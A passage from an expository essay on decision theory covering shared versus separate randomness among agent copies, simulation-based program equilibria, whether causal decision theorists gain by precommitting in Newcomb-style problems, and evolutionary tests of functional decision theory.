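2. He could send one that cooperates 99% of the time instead. An Alice who simulates it will still trust it, since she expects 0.99 × 20 − 0.01 × 100 = 18.8.
3. The same reasoning lets him lower the figure further, until trusting is worth exactly nothing to her. That happens at 100/120, or about 83.3%. The 2 she paid for the simulation doesn't hold him back, because she has already spent it by the time she decides.
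4. Alice can foresee all this. Simulating would cost her 2 and gain her nothing, so she doesn't simulate.
5. Without a simulation to worry about, Bob sends a robot that defects, and Alice walks out.

They both get 0, although each would have earned a lot if Alice could have foreseen the robot's draw. Bob is exploiting a threshold, as the player with two quantum coins does, but Alice can refuse to play, whereas Omega fills the box anyway. Kovařík and colleagues prove that in any game where the robot sees Alice's move before it acts, simulating the odds can't produce a new equilibrium that is better for both players. In this example, Bob could solve the problem by also revealing that his robot makes no random choices, because Alice could then work out its move from its odds.

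Simulating the odds does help if Alice has a good alternative to full trust. Suppose she can also give partial trust by placing the money somewhere safer, where cooperation earns each of them 10 and a defecting robot can take only 25 from her, and the robot can't tell which option she chose. She now prefers full trust to partial trust only if the robot cooperates at least 75/85 of the time, or about 88.2%. If Bob goes below that, she switches to partial trust and his payoff drops, so he stops at 88.2%, where trusting him is still worth about 5.9 to her. In equilibrium, he sends an 88.2% cooperator most of the time and a pure defector 8% of the time, while Alice either simulates or gives partial trust without simulating. She earns about 3.4 and he earns about 17.2.

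Kovařík and colleagues find that it also helps when the players need to coordinate as well as trust each other, and when the robot has something to lose from being completely predictable. In the second case, a simulation that reveals the odds but not the draw can be better for both players than one that reveals everything, because Bob would be unwilling to cooperate if Alice could foresee his robot's exact move.

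## Should copies of an agent make the same random draw or separate ones?

Copies that run the same computation on the same input act alike, unless the computation uses a random draw and each copy makes its own. An agent with copies therefore has to decide both the odds of a random choice and whether its copies draw separately or all act on a single draw. A single draw that several agents or copies can all use is called shared randomness.

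### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) describes a driver in a bar who is planning his trip home. The first highway exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0 to him, and the second leads home, worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, worth 1. The exits look the same, and he won't remember whether he has already passed one.

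The driver is one person, but he is in the same position as two copies. He has to use the same rule at both exits, and at either one he can't tell what he did or will do at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an older interpretation by Isbell, in which the decision-maker is an organisation that gives all its agents the same instructions.

Always exiting earns 0 and always continuing earns 1. Suppose he makes a separate draw at each exit and continues with probability p. He gets home with probability p(1 − p) and reaches the motel with probability p², so his average payoff is

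4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Even a fair coin gives him 1.25.

Now suppose he makes one draw in the bar and obeys it at both exits. He continues twice with probability p and otherwise takes the first exit, so he averages p, which is at most 1. He never gets home, because that requires doing different things at the two exits. In general, a single draw at the outset only selects one of the fixed plans, so its value is an average of theirs and can't exceed the best of them. Isbell proved that separate draws can beat every fixed plan only if the agent may face the same situation twice without knowing it. (This applies to agents with no opponent.)

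Piccione and Rubinstein call the example a paradox because the driver seems to have a reason to change his plan on the road, even though he has learned nothing since he left the bar. If he continues with probability 2/3, he reaches the first exit on every trip and the second on two trips out of three. When he comes to an exit, he should therefore be 60% sure that it is the first. If he keeps that figure fixed, the best p is 1/3. But a driver who always used 1/3 would get an average payoff of only 1.

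Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is a paradox. One way to see why is to let the driver choose only what to do at the exit in front of him, assuming that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one:

- exiting is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

The two are equal, so he has no reason to change his plan. The calculation that gave 1/3 varied p at both exits but held the 60% fixed, even though it depends on p.

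Wei Dai's forum post *The Absent-Minded Driver* applies updateless decision theory (UDT), which doesn't use the probability that the driver is at the first exit. The agent's program receives a separate random string at each exit, and the best program exits on a third of the possible strings. Without the strings, the program can only always exit or always continue, and the better of these plans earns 1.

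### Two copies and an enemy

Separate draws help the driver because he needs to act differently at the two exits, but they hurt copies that need to do the same thing. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) describes a game that has no equilibrium because one player forgets what she has done. *Cached correlated randomization*, another forum post, relays a version with copies.

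Alice has two copies, and each has to pick one of two coffee shops without communicating. Alice gains 5 if the copies meet. Her enemy Bob also picks a shop, and Alice loses 1 if he picks the shop where they meet. Bob's payoff is the negative of hers.

| How the copies choose | Alice's average |
|---|---|
| One fair coin for both, hidden from Bob | 5 − 1/2 = 4.5 |
| One shop for both, which Bob foresees | 5 − 1 = 4 |
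| Separate fair coins | 1/2 × 5 − 1/4 × 1 = 2.25 |

If the copies can only randomise separately, the game has no equilibrium. Let each copy go to the first shop with probability a, and let Bob go there with probability b. Alice's average is

a²(5 − b) + (1 − a)²(4 + b)

1. Both 5 − b and 4 + b are positive, so the graph of this expression against a is U-shaped. Whatever Bob does, Alice does best at one of the ends, with a = 1 or a = 0.
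2. If a = 1, both copies go to the first shop, and Bob's best reply is to go there too.
3. Alice then gets 4 at the first shop and would get 5 at the second, so she prefers a = 0.
4. Bob's best reply to a = 0 is the second shop, and then Alice prefers the first again.

Bob can make Alice indifferent between the shops by tossing a fair coin, since either is then worth 4.5 to her. But once she chooses one, he does better by going there than by tossing the coin. Giving the two copies different odds wouldn't help, because any chance of missing each other leaves Alice with less than she would get from the better shop.

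*Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a penalty shoot-out with the same structure. The shooter picks left or right before the whistle and again just before the kick, when she has forgotten her first choice. She gets 3 if both choices agree and the goalkeeper dives the other way, and −1 otherwise. If the goalkeeper foresees her direction, she gets −1. With two separate fair coins, she scores a quarter of the time and averages 0. If she could use one hidden coin for both choices, she would score half the time and average 1.

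Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall* that every finite game has an equilibrium under a weaker definition, which treats each of a player's decision points as a separate self. In the coffee-shop game, one such equilibrium has both copies and Bob tossing separate fair coins. If a copy takes the other copy's coin as given, each shop is worth 2.25 to it, so neither copy has a reason to change. But this leaves Alice with the worst result in the table. Tewolde and colleagues also consider a version based on evidential decision theory, in which an agent assumes that if it changes its choice, it makes the same change everywhere it faces the same situation. If the two copies can't tell themselves apart, the coffee-shop game has no equilibrium of that kind either.

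### Matching, differing and being seen

Whether copies should share a random draw or make separate ones depends on whether they gain by matching or by differing, and on who else can predict the draw. The table adds one case to those above, in which two copies get $10 if they choose differently between A and B. This case is like Dai's example of the numbered copies, except that these copies have no numbers to tell them apart.

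| Problem | One hidden draw | Separate draws | One draw the enemy foresees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absent-minded driver | At most 1 | 4/3 | No enemy |
| Copies who must differ | $0 | $5 | No enemy |
| Coffee shops | 4.5 | 2.25 | 4 |
| Penalty shoot-out | 1 | 0 | −1 |

If the copies can't share a hidden draw, they have to choose between being predictable and risking a mismatch. Alice should be predictable in the coffee-shop game, where Bob's company lowers her payoff by only 1. In the penalty shoot-out, the shooter should risk a mismatch, since a goalkeeper who foresees her direction saves every shot.

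Separate draws are much less useful than knowing which copy you are. If the two copies are numbered, they can agree on a policy that earns $10 every time. Similarly, a driver who could tell the exits apart would always get 4.

### Storing random numbers for later

*Cached correlated randomization* proposes that an agent who expects to play games like Wichardt's should generate a long list of random numbers now and keep it in memory, so that any later copies of her will have the same list. In the coffee-shop game, both copies can look up the next number and go to the first shop if it is odd and the second if it is even. If Bob tosses a fair coin, nobody can gain by changing, so the game has an equilibrium in which Alice averages 4.5.

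The post calls such an agent "UDT1.2", but the proposal doesn't change how UDT evaluates policies. The stored number becomes part of each copy's input, and a policy can already assign a different act to each input. The agent now prepares that input in advance. An updateless agent who foresees such games has good reason to do this, since it raises her average from 4 to 4.5.

The post says the change might not deserve a version number, because nobody had specified how UDT should behave against other players. The agent also has to make the list before anyone copies her, and the copies have to use the same entry. If one copy has played an extra game and is one entry ahead, their choices are independent again and Alice averages 2.25.

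Tewolde and colleagues exclude draws that coordinate a player's separate choices, because such draws count as a form of memory and their model is meant to study players without memory. This is a fair objection if the stored list is meant to solve Wichardt's original problem, since a penalty taker who could look up a number from before the whistle could just as well have written down "left". The objection matters less for an agent that really has copies, because software copies normally inherit the original's memory.

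The list must also stay secret. A reader of the post replied that he used to practise generating random-looking digits in his head, starting from the date, and that any of his methods would work for this sort of game. His methods would make the copies match, but Bob knows the date too. If he also knows the method, he can work out the shop, and Alice is back to 4.

A stored list of random numbers doesn't replace separate draws. An absent-minded driver who looked up the same entry at both exits would average at most 1. If he crossed off each entry as he used it, he would do even better by using the marks to work out which exit he had reached.

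### A password that the predictor lacks

A similar idea came up in a discussion under *Identity and quining in UDT*, a forum post about problems designed to defeat a particular decision theory, here called XDT. In the hardest version, Omega runs copies of the agent many times and records how often they choose each act. It does the same for XDT and penalises the agent if the two records closely match. An agent who follows XDT seems bound to lose, however she randomises, because her odds of choosing each act are the same as XDT's.

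The proposed escape is to give the agent a random "password" before Omega copies her. All her copies have it, but nothing else does, including Omega. The copies can then all choose the act the password selects, so Omega's runs of the agent all produce that act. Its runs of XDT lack the password and have no tendency to produce that act. The two records therefore differ, although the agent is still following XDT.

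One participant objected that this defeats the purpose of having a predictor. The proposer answered that the aim is a decision theory that does as well as possible on the widest natural class of problems, and that this class still includes Newcomb's problem. The answer seems right about Newcomb's problem. The password gives the agent no advantage there because Omega's copy of her has it too, so the copy still takes one box if and only if she does.

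The objection is more convincing in the problem the password is meant to solve. If Omega can copy the agent's whole memory, it could presumably read the password and give it to XDT. The proposal works only if Omega can run the copies without looking inside them or passing on what they contain.

### Programs that simulate one another

Programs that simulate each other also have to choose between shared and separate draws. Simulation has a practical advantage over FairBot's proofs because you can run a large neural network even if you can't prove anything about it. When two of Oesterheld's earlier simulation-based programs meet, the nested simulations end because each one has a small probability ε of cooperating immediately.

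With three players, each program has to simulate two others, and each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. If ε is 5%, that is 1.9, which means about 600 simulations at the tenth level and no guarantee of ever finishing. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solve this by making all the simulations stop together. Each program reads its random numbers, all between 0 and 1, from a list that it can also pass on to its simulations:

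1. Count the numbers before the first one that is below ε. Call this count T.
2. If T is 0, choose a move at once.
3. Otherwise, simulate all the programs, including yourself, on shortened versions of the list, with the first 1, 2, … up to T numbers removed.
4. Treat the results as the earlier rounds of a repeated game, and choose a move in response.

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the list begins 0.62, 0.31, 0.88, 0.02. T is 3, so the program runs simulations on lists for which T is 2, 1 and 0. Every simulation has a smaller T than the program that started it, so the nesting is at most three levels deep. Many of the simulations are duplicates, and for small ε the expected running time is infinite unless the programs store and reuse their results.

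If all the programs read the same list of random numbers, they simulate the same history and can punish anyone who deviates in it. Cooper and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. The programs can sustain any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as each player gets more than the others could force her down to.

The programs check whether a simulated program has read its own private list, so that players can't hide deviations in private draws. They can punish it for doing so even if they don't see the result. This rule can be awkward for a player who has to choose a password, an example Oesterheld gives in *49 – Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026). If she uses the shared list, everyone can work out her password, and only the threat of punishment keeps them from using it.

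### What fails without a shared draw

Cooper and colleagues show what can go wrong with a game about three pirates who have plundered 30 gold pieces. Each can cooperate, defect or hire a lawyer:

- If all three cooperate, each gets 10.
- If one pirate hires a lawyer and the others cooperate, that pirate gets 9 and the others still get 10.
- If at least two hire a lawyer, all three get 9.
- If anyone defects and fewer than two hire a lawyer, the first two defectors in numerical order get 14 each and everyone else gets nothing.

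With shared randomness, full cooperation is an equilibrium. If one pirate defects in the simulated history, the other two both see it and hire lawyers, which limits the defector to 9.

Now give each pirate a separate list. Pirate 1 submits a program that defects with probability 3/4. It decides by looking at the number just after the one that stops the simulations. No simulation removes that number, so within any one pirate's simulations, pirate 1 either always defects or never does. Pirates 2 and 3 each see him defect with probability 3/4, independently of each other and of what he actually does. If each responds by hiring a lawyer, they both do so only 9/16 of the time. Pirate 1's average is

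1/4 × (7/16 × 10 + 9/16 × 9) + 3/4 × (7/16 × 14 + 9/16 × 9) = 10.75

If they respond by defecting instead, he averages about 10.66. Both are more than the 10 he gets by cooperating, so full cooperation is not an equilibrium.

More elaborate simulations don't solve the problem. Cooper and colleagues define the depth of a program's run as the number of levels of simulation inside it, which depends on its random numbers. A pirate can choose to defect only in deep runs, and the others can detect this only when their own runs are deeper still. Suppose pirate 1 defects whenever his depth is at least t, where t is the highest level that he reaches at least 3/4 of the time. To deter him, pirate 2 has to reach t + 1 at least 3/4 of the time. But pirate 2 can then do the same at t + 1, and to deter him, pirate 1 would have to reach t + 2 at least 3/4 of the time, which contradicts the choice of t.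 The proof assumes that programs can't punish others by running forever. Programs that compare source code can sustain full cooperation here without a shared draw, so the limit applies to simulation and not to program games in general.

Separate draws are enough if punishments don't have to coincide. In another of the paper's games, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect and keep 8 for themselves. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. A player who defects with probability q gains 5q on average. The other two each detect this with probability at least q(1 − ε), and each can respond by lowering her payoff by 3. Her expected loss is therefore at least 6q(1 − ε), which exceeds the gain if ε is below 1/6. The two punishments don't have to come together because each lowers her payoff by a fixed amount. Cooper and colleagues prove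 a folk theorem that doesn't require shared randomness for all games in which the players' moves add separate amounts to each payoff.

Sometimes a program needs separate draws. Player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2, who receives $6 and can return $4 (fair) or keep it all (greedy). Suppose player 2's program is greedy with probability q, and player 1 simulates it once and sends the money only if the simulation is fair. Player 2 then averages (1 − q)(2 + 4q), which is $2.25 at q = 1/4 and only $2 at q = 0, so player 2 gains from being greedy some of the time. If player 1 instead runs two simulations with independent random numbers and requires both to be fair, the average is (1 − q)²(2 + 4q), which is highest at q = 0, so player 2's best choice is a program that is always fair. Two simulations with the same random numbers would be no better than one, because they would always give the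 same result.

A shared list also requires the players to coordinate before the game. Filan points out that the world has many public sources of random numbers, and many ways of turning them into a signal to stop. Oesterheld agrees that this is a drawback, and says that some of the results depend on the players coordinating all these details exactly. Programs with different values of ε still finish, but they no longer correspond neatly to players in a repeated game. Programs with different public sources also finish, but their draws are as independent as if each had used a private list.

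## Can a causal decision theorist get the same gains by committing in advance?

In a program game, a causal decision theorist can have a good reason to submit a program that cooperates, because the other player's program will read it and respond. She can have this reason even though she sees no point in the cooperative move itself. Whether causal decision theory (CDT) misses the gains from cooperation therefore depends on when the agent decides and who can see her decision.

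### One dilemma, three situations

In the Prisoner's Dilemma used so far, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and a lone defector gets 3. The other player isn't a copy of you, but he reads whatever he can of how you decide. If he can read you, he cooperates only if he sees that you will cooperate with him.

Suppose first that you follow CDT, he can read your whole program, and you decide only when it is time to move. By then he has finished reading. Whatever he concluded, you get 1 more by defecting, so you will defect. He can see this in your code, so he defects too, and you get 1.

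Now suppose you can replace your program before he reads it. Your choice of program then causally affects his move. If you submit one that always defects, he defects and you get 1. If you submit one that cooperates with anyone who cooperates with it, you get 2, so CDT recommends the second program.

CDT may recommend it even if you don't know whom you will meet. Let r be the probability that the other player is a conditional cooperator and c the probability that he cooperates with everyone. Otherwise he always defects. Your expected payoffs are:

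- conditional program: 2r + 2c + (1 − r − c)
- unconditional defection: r + 3c + (1 − r − c)

The difference is r − c, so the conditional program is better if conditional cooperators are more common than unconditional ones.

Finally, suppose nobody can read you. The other player has to go by what he expects of strangers, and cooperates with some probability y. You defect and get 1 + 2y on average. If y is above one half, this is more than the 2 the committed agent gets, so an unreadable agent does best among people who are this trusting.

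The table compares these results with those of an agent who follows timeless decision theory (TDT).

| | CDT agent | TDT agent |
|---|---|---|
| He reads you, and you decide when you move | 1 | 2 |
| You can replace your program before he reads it | 2 | 2 |
| He can't read you | 1 + 2y | 1 + 2y |

The two theories differ only in the first row. There the TDT agent treats his forecast as depending on her decision, so she cooperates without having bound herself to anything. (If the players were twins, the third row would differ too, because TDT agents cooperate with twins they can't see.)

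The second row assumes that you lose nothing by binding yourself and that the other player notices. Yudkowsky discusses a game by the philosopher Edward McClennen in which neither is guaranteed. A player called Row moves first and either trusts the other player, Column, or takes precautions. Column then plays fair or takes advantage. The table lists Row's payoff first.

| | Column plays fair | Column takes advantage |
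|---|---|---|
| Row trusts | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Row takes precautions | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column always gains 1 by taking advantage. Row foresees this and takes precautions, so both get 2. If Column could give up 0.2 to bind himself to playing fair, Row would trust him and he would get 2.8. But if Row didn't notice the commitment, she would still take precautions, and Column would get only 0.8. A safer commitment would be to play fair only if Row trusts him. If Row didn't notice that commitment, Column would lose only the 0.2.

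### Rewriting yourself in advance

Yudkowsky calls a way of deciding reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it would rather use a different one. Suppose a CDT agent can edit her own code, wants only money, and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor next week. If she leaves her code alone, the predictor will find a two-boxer and she will get $1,000. If she edits it to take only the opaque box, the predictor will find a one-boxer and she will get $1,000,000. The edit causes the million to be there, so by CDT she should make it. An agent would refuse only if she valued causal reasoning for its own sake more than the money.

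A causal decision theorist can commit in advance without knowing which problem she will face. Yudkowsky describes an ideal agent, Gloria, who knows how her payoff depends on what she decides and always makes the decision with the highest expected payoff. Reena, a CDT agent who expects to meet some kind of predictor, can resolve to do whatever Gloria would do. When nobody predicts her decision, Gloria and CDT make the same choice, so she loses nothing by making this resolution. Yudkowsky concludes that Reena turns herself wholly into Gloria. More generally, he claims that a causal or evidential decision-maker who could edit herself would choose to imitate a timeless one on a large class of problems.

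His example for evidential agents is Newcomb's Soda. In a trial, you drink one of two sodas, assigned at random. One creates an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and everyone who drinks it later receives $1,000,000. The other creates an unconscious desire for vanilla and brings no prize. You then choose an ice cream, and get $1,000 if you eat vanilla. Of the people who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda.

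When an evidential decision theorist makes this choice, she values chocolate at $900,000 and vanilla at $101,000. If she could bind herself before the trial assigned the sodas, her choice would not be evidence about which soda she would get. Chocolate would then be worth $500,000 and vanilla $501,000, so she would bind herself to vanilla, which CDT and TDT agents choose anyway.

A CDT agent who expects to deal with the same people again may not need to bind herself. If a predictor forecasts her choice in each round of Newcomb's problem from her earlier choices, leaving the $1,000 now can bring her $1,000,000 in the next round. But this incentive disappears if both know there will be exactly five rounds. She will take both boxes in the fifth round because there is no later round to affect. The predictor knows this and will leave the opaque box empty in that round whatever she does in the fourth.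 She therefore has no reason to leave the $1,000 in the fourth round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round. Reputation also doesn't help her if the predictor bases its forecast on reading her mind rather than on her past choices.

### Predictions made before the change

Reena's resolution earns her money only through what it causes, and it can't cause a prediction already made. Suppose a CDT agent edits her code on 1 June and will face two separate Newcomb problems in August. One predictor scanned her on 1 May and either filled the opaque box or left it empty that day. The other will scan her on 1 July. Both are right 99% of the time.

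On 1 June she works out what each possible line of code would cause:

- For the July scan, a line that makes her take one box is worth $990,000, and a line that makes her take both is worth $11,000.
- For the May scan, the contents of the box are already settled. If the probability that it is full is m, taking one box is worth m × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more.

She therefore programs herself to take one box if the scan came after 1 June and both boxes if it came before. The May predictor is good enough to foresee the edit and its result, so has almost certainly left the box empty.

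| | May scan | July scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT agent, no edit | $11,000 | $11,000 | $22,000 |
| CDT agent, edit on 1 June | $11,000 | $990,000 | $1,001,000 |
| TDT agent | $990,000 | $990,000 | $1,980,000 |

The edit earns her $979,000, but she misses out on another $979,000 because she made it too late. She has no reason to correct this afterwards, since any later edit would also come after the May scan.

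To influence a prediction, a causal decision theorist must commit before the predictor gets his information, which may be long before he makes his forecast. If he scans her in May and makes his forecast from that scan in July, she can't affect it by editing herself in June. The same applies to copies in a prisoner's dilemma. If somebody copied her on 1 May and the two copies can't see each other, neither can change the other by editing herself in June. Each will therefore include an exception that lets her defect against the other, and both will get 1. If she had edited herself in April to cooperate with her copies, both would have inherited the edit and they would get 2 each.

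So Yudkowsky goes too far in saying that Reena becomes Gloria completely. A general resolution protects her against problems she didn't foresee, but not against predictions made before she adopted it. She therefore does best to commit as early as she can, and the same incentive drives commitment races.

Some theories try to build an earlier standpoint into the rule for choosing, so that the agent doesn't need to have done anything in advance. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene, 2018) examines three of them. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if following it maximised expected utility at some earlier time. He didn't specify which time, which matters because in the example above the plan that looks best in April differs from the one that looks best in June.

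McClennen's answer was to use the moment when the agent actually made a resolution. This doesn't help an agent who first hears about the prediction when she is offered the boxes, as in the usual story, because she had no earlier chance to make a resolution.

Christopher Meacham's agent follows the plan she would have chosen from her initial opinions, before she had any evidence. With only those opinions, she couldn't tell whether the prediction had already been made. Let k be the probability that it is still to come, and suppose the predictor is almost perfect. Planning to take one box gains her $999,000 if the prediction is still to come and costs her $1,000 if it has already been made. She should plan to take one box only if k is above 0.001, and Greene doubts that anyone could say what k is for an agent with no evidence.

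Greene notes that functional decision theory (FDT) may avoid the difficulty because it evaluates choices by what depends on the output of the agent's decision function, regardless of when it happens. This includes even predictions made before the agent was born. Greene's own approach doesn't cover those predictions, because the agent's decision theory had no causal influence on them and any success is due to whatever produced the agent.

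### Which problems are fair

An agent's losses count against her way of deciding only if the problem is fair. Suppose a superintelligence will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by taking the first in alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. It can see your thoughts, so you can't pretend. If you could edit your own mind, you would make yourself choose alphabetically, but this is no evidence that choosing alphabetically is a good way to decide. You can invent a similar problem to penalise any decision theory.

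Yudkowsky therefore classifies problems by which facts about the agent can affect her payoff.

| Class | Facts that can affect the payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action-determined | What she has actually done | Pressing one of two buttons with fixed prizes |
| Decision-determined | What she does or would do | Newcomb's problem |
| Neither | Anything else, such as her genes or how she reasons | The alphabetical boxes |

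Every action-determined problem is also decision-determined. No agent can systematically do better than a well-informed CDT agent on action-determined problems, and none can do better than Gloria on decision-determined problems. Nozick's original version of Newcomb's problem belongs to neither class because it has a special rule for people who toss coins.

Whether a program game is decision-determined depends on the opponent. A game against CliqueBot isn't, because CliqueBot defects against any program whose text differs from its own, even one that would have cooperated. A game against FairBot comes closer because FairBot responds to whether you cooperate with it, although it also has to be able to prove that you will.

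To classify a problem, you need to know how it produces the payoffs; a record of who did well isn't enough. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, everyone who took vaccine A was ill for a week, and the few who took vaccine B were ill for a month. But everyone who took B had the same genotype. People with another genotype would be ill for only a day after taking B, and if they know this, they should take it despite the record.

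A causal decision theorist can say that only action-determined problems are fair, since it seems unjust to penalise someone for an act they haven't performed. She might add that decision-making exists to bring about good consequences, and that a predictor who responds to the decision itself is exploiting a side effect.

Yudkowsky answers with Derek Parfit's story of a hitchhiker. You are stranded in the desert, and a selfish driver would have to spend $20 on food and petrol to rescue you. You promise him $100 when you reach town, where nothing can make you pay. He will take you if he thinks you are more than 20% likely to pay. If you are a CDT agent, you won't pay once you are in town, and if the driver can tell, he will leave you behind. He is only trying not to lose $20, and he doesn't care how you reason or want to reward irrationality. People make judgements like his about one another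 all the time.

### The argument from success

If decision-determined problems are fair, the old complaint that two-boxers end up poor becomes a proper argument:

1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who take one box foreseeably end up richer than agents who take both.
2. All the agents want money, and all have accurate beliefs about the problem.
3. The payoff depends only on what an agent decides or would decide.
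4. If one way of choosing foreseeably earns more than another under these conditions, it is the more rational way to choose.
5. So it is more rational to take one box.

Causal decision theorists accept the first two premises. Allan Gibbard and William Harper said that the predictor richly rewards predicted irrationality, which can sound like a denial of the third. Greene points out that the predictor has no rule about irrationality. The predictor puts in the million if he predicts one-boxing, so someone who takes one box for a silly reason gets it too.

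James Joyce's reply is more effective because he attacks the fourth premise. In his version, Irene turns down the $1,000 and is rich, while Rachel takes it and isn't. Rachel can admit that she wishes she were Irene's type. She envies Irene's options, which were $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, while her own were $0 and $1,000. Rachel took the better of her two options, and Irene took the worse of hers.

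Yudkowsky replies that to have Irene's options, Rachel only needed to be someone who takes one box, for whatever reason, and didn't need different genes or a different past. This is a good answer to the question of what kind of agent to be, and a causal decision theorist who can edit herself acts on it. It is a less good answer to the question of what Rachel should do once her options are fixed, since no choice she makes then will give her Irene's. The fourth premise requires both questions to have the same answer, so anyone who thinks the answers can differ will reject it.

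Gibbard and Harper also thought the argument proved too much. When both boxes are transparent, it implies that someone already holding the million should leave the $1,000 behind, which they considered absurd. Evidential decision theorists take the $1,000 in that case, so the argument counts against them as well. Greene accepts this and concludes that winning in the ordinary problem doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory, because the theory doesn't also win in the transparent one.

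Greene compares testing a decision theory with testing a drug, where the researcher decides what to vary and then measures the effect. If you vary the act and keep the prediction fixed, taking both boxes adds $1,000. If you vary the agent's decision theory and let the prediction change with it, theories that recommend one box add about $999,000. Both experiments measure causal effects, so you can believe that only causal effects matter and still favour one box, as long as you think decision theories are the right thing to test. In the smoking lesion problem, neither the act nor the theory affects the lesion, so smoking has the better result in both experiments.

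To keep the test fair, Greene assumes that agents have accurate beliefs and unlimited time to think, and excludes problems that reward or punish a theory by name. The comparison clarifies the dispute, but it doesn't show which experiment measures rationality. Greene's main reason for testing theories is that it would be odd if rationality were a handicap, but Joyce's Rachel already has an answer to that. Greene also suspects that no single decision theory does best on every fair problem.

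### Shocks at Newcomb University

*Newcomb University* (Elga 2020) presents the argument from success as a short play. In it, Professor Causey, a causal decision theorist, keeps putting his finger into electrical outlets. Each outlet scans the brain of anyone who approaches and predicts whether they will touch it.

| | Outlet predicted a touch | Outlet predicted no touch |
|---|---|---|
| Touch | Ordinary shock | Pleasant melody |
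| Don't touch | Slightly worse shock | Nothing |

Causey touches every outlet he passes because touching is better in both columns, and he gets a shock every time. Nobody has ever heard the melody. New students who haven't yet taken his course leave the outlets alone and don't get shocked.

Causal decision theorists can defend him in the usual way, by pointing out that both of his options lead to a shock each time and he chooses the milder one. He may be foolish for not becoming someone who leaves outlets alone, or for working in that building at all, but those are different choices.

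In the next scene, Professor Evidentia is about to fire a stun gun at a visitor, Ms Neutra, for Neutra's own good. Last week, a device predicted whether Evidentia would fire, and gave Neutra twenty shocks if it predicted that she wouldn't. Evidentia reasons that if she fires, Neutra will almost certainly have had one shock in total, and if she doesn't, twenty. Neutra remembers whether she was shocked last week. When she tries to tell Evidentia, Evidentia covers her own ears, because either answer would persuade her not to fire, and the device would have predicted that.

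The two professors' problems have the same structure, so if Causey should leave the outlets alone, Evidentia should fire. Yet most people's first reaction is that both are behaving absurdly. Elga suspects that the details mislead us, for instance because we half believe that the outlets are ordinary, so he doesn't conclude that both theories are wrong. He says that a defender of either theory has to explain away the intuitions against it.

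FDT has this problem too. An FDT agent would leave the outlets alone, but she would also fire at Neutra. If the device's forecast depended on what she would do after hearing what happened last week, she would fire even after learning that there had been no shocks, for the same reason that she leaves $1,000 in a transparent box. Anyone who counts Causey's shocks as evidence against CDT should also be willing to defend the FDT agent's choice to fire.

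### An evolutionary test

In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) tried to settle the issue by simulation. In the first of three games, 10,000 agents play one-off Prisoner's Dilemmas in random pairs. Mutual cooperation gives each player 7, mutual defection gives each 4, and a lone defector gets 10 while the cooperator gets 1. Each payoff is three times the one used here, plus 1.

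There are three types of agent. Cooperators always cooperate, Defectors always defect and represent CDT, and FDT agents calculate what to do. Before each game, each player receives a signal about the other's type that is right 90% of the time. An FDT agent combines the signal with each type's share of the population to estimate whether she is facing another FDT agent. She assumes that an FDT agent who got the same signal will make the same move. When the three types are equally common, she cooperates if the signal is "FDT" and defects otherwise.

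In the first generation, FDT agents average 6.8, Defectors 6.1 and Cooperators 3.1. After every 100 rounds, 1% of the population is replaced, with high earners more likely to reproduce and low earners more likely to die. Another 0.1% change type at random.

FDT agents came to dominate, and they did well again in six runs with random payoffs. When the signal was about 65% accurate, they eventually became dominant, but at 60% or below they never found it worthwhile to cooperate, so they did no better than Defectors.

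They also won when Defectors began with a large majority, but only because of the random changes of type. Without those, Defectors continued to outnumber them by about nine to one. Topper infers that CDT populations, unlike FDT populations, are open to invasion.

With a 90% accurate signal, FDT agents can invade a population of Defectors only if they make up more than about 6% of it. An FDT agent who cooperates when the signal is "FDT" averages 6.7 against another FDT agent and 3.85 against a Defector. A Defector averages 4.3 against an FDT agent and 4 against another Defector. If f is the share of FDT agents and everyone else is a Defector, FDT agents do better than Defectors when 2.4f > 0.15(1 − f). Gauthier's condition similarly requires conditional cooperators to be common enough and good enough at recognising one another.

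Three features of the model limit what it can tell us about decision theories:

- The signal reveals an agent's type, and no type can fake it. A defector who looked exactly like an FDT agent would average 9.4 against FDT agents, who average only 6.7 against each other.
- Defectors can't commit. A CDT agent who could edit herself before the signal went out would have a reason to become a conditional cooperator, so the study compares only agents who decide at the moment of acting.
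- FDT agents respond to the signal even when they should ignore it. In a population made up entirely of FDT agents, they still defect whenever the signal wrongly indicates another type, which Topper acknowledges as a flaw.

The second game is Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, which Topper treats as equivalent to Parfit's hitchhiker. The predictor is right 99% of the time, and the prizes are 10,000 and 1,000. If an agent sees only the small prize, she takes it. FDT agents average 9,910 and CDT agents average 1,100. FDT spread so quickly that the population after 200 generations was the same whether it began with equal numbers of FDT and CDT agents or with CDT agents alone. But the simulation makes more copies of agents who earn more, so this result follows from the averages, which causal decision theorists don't dispute.

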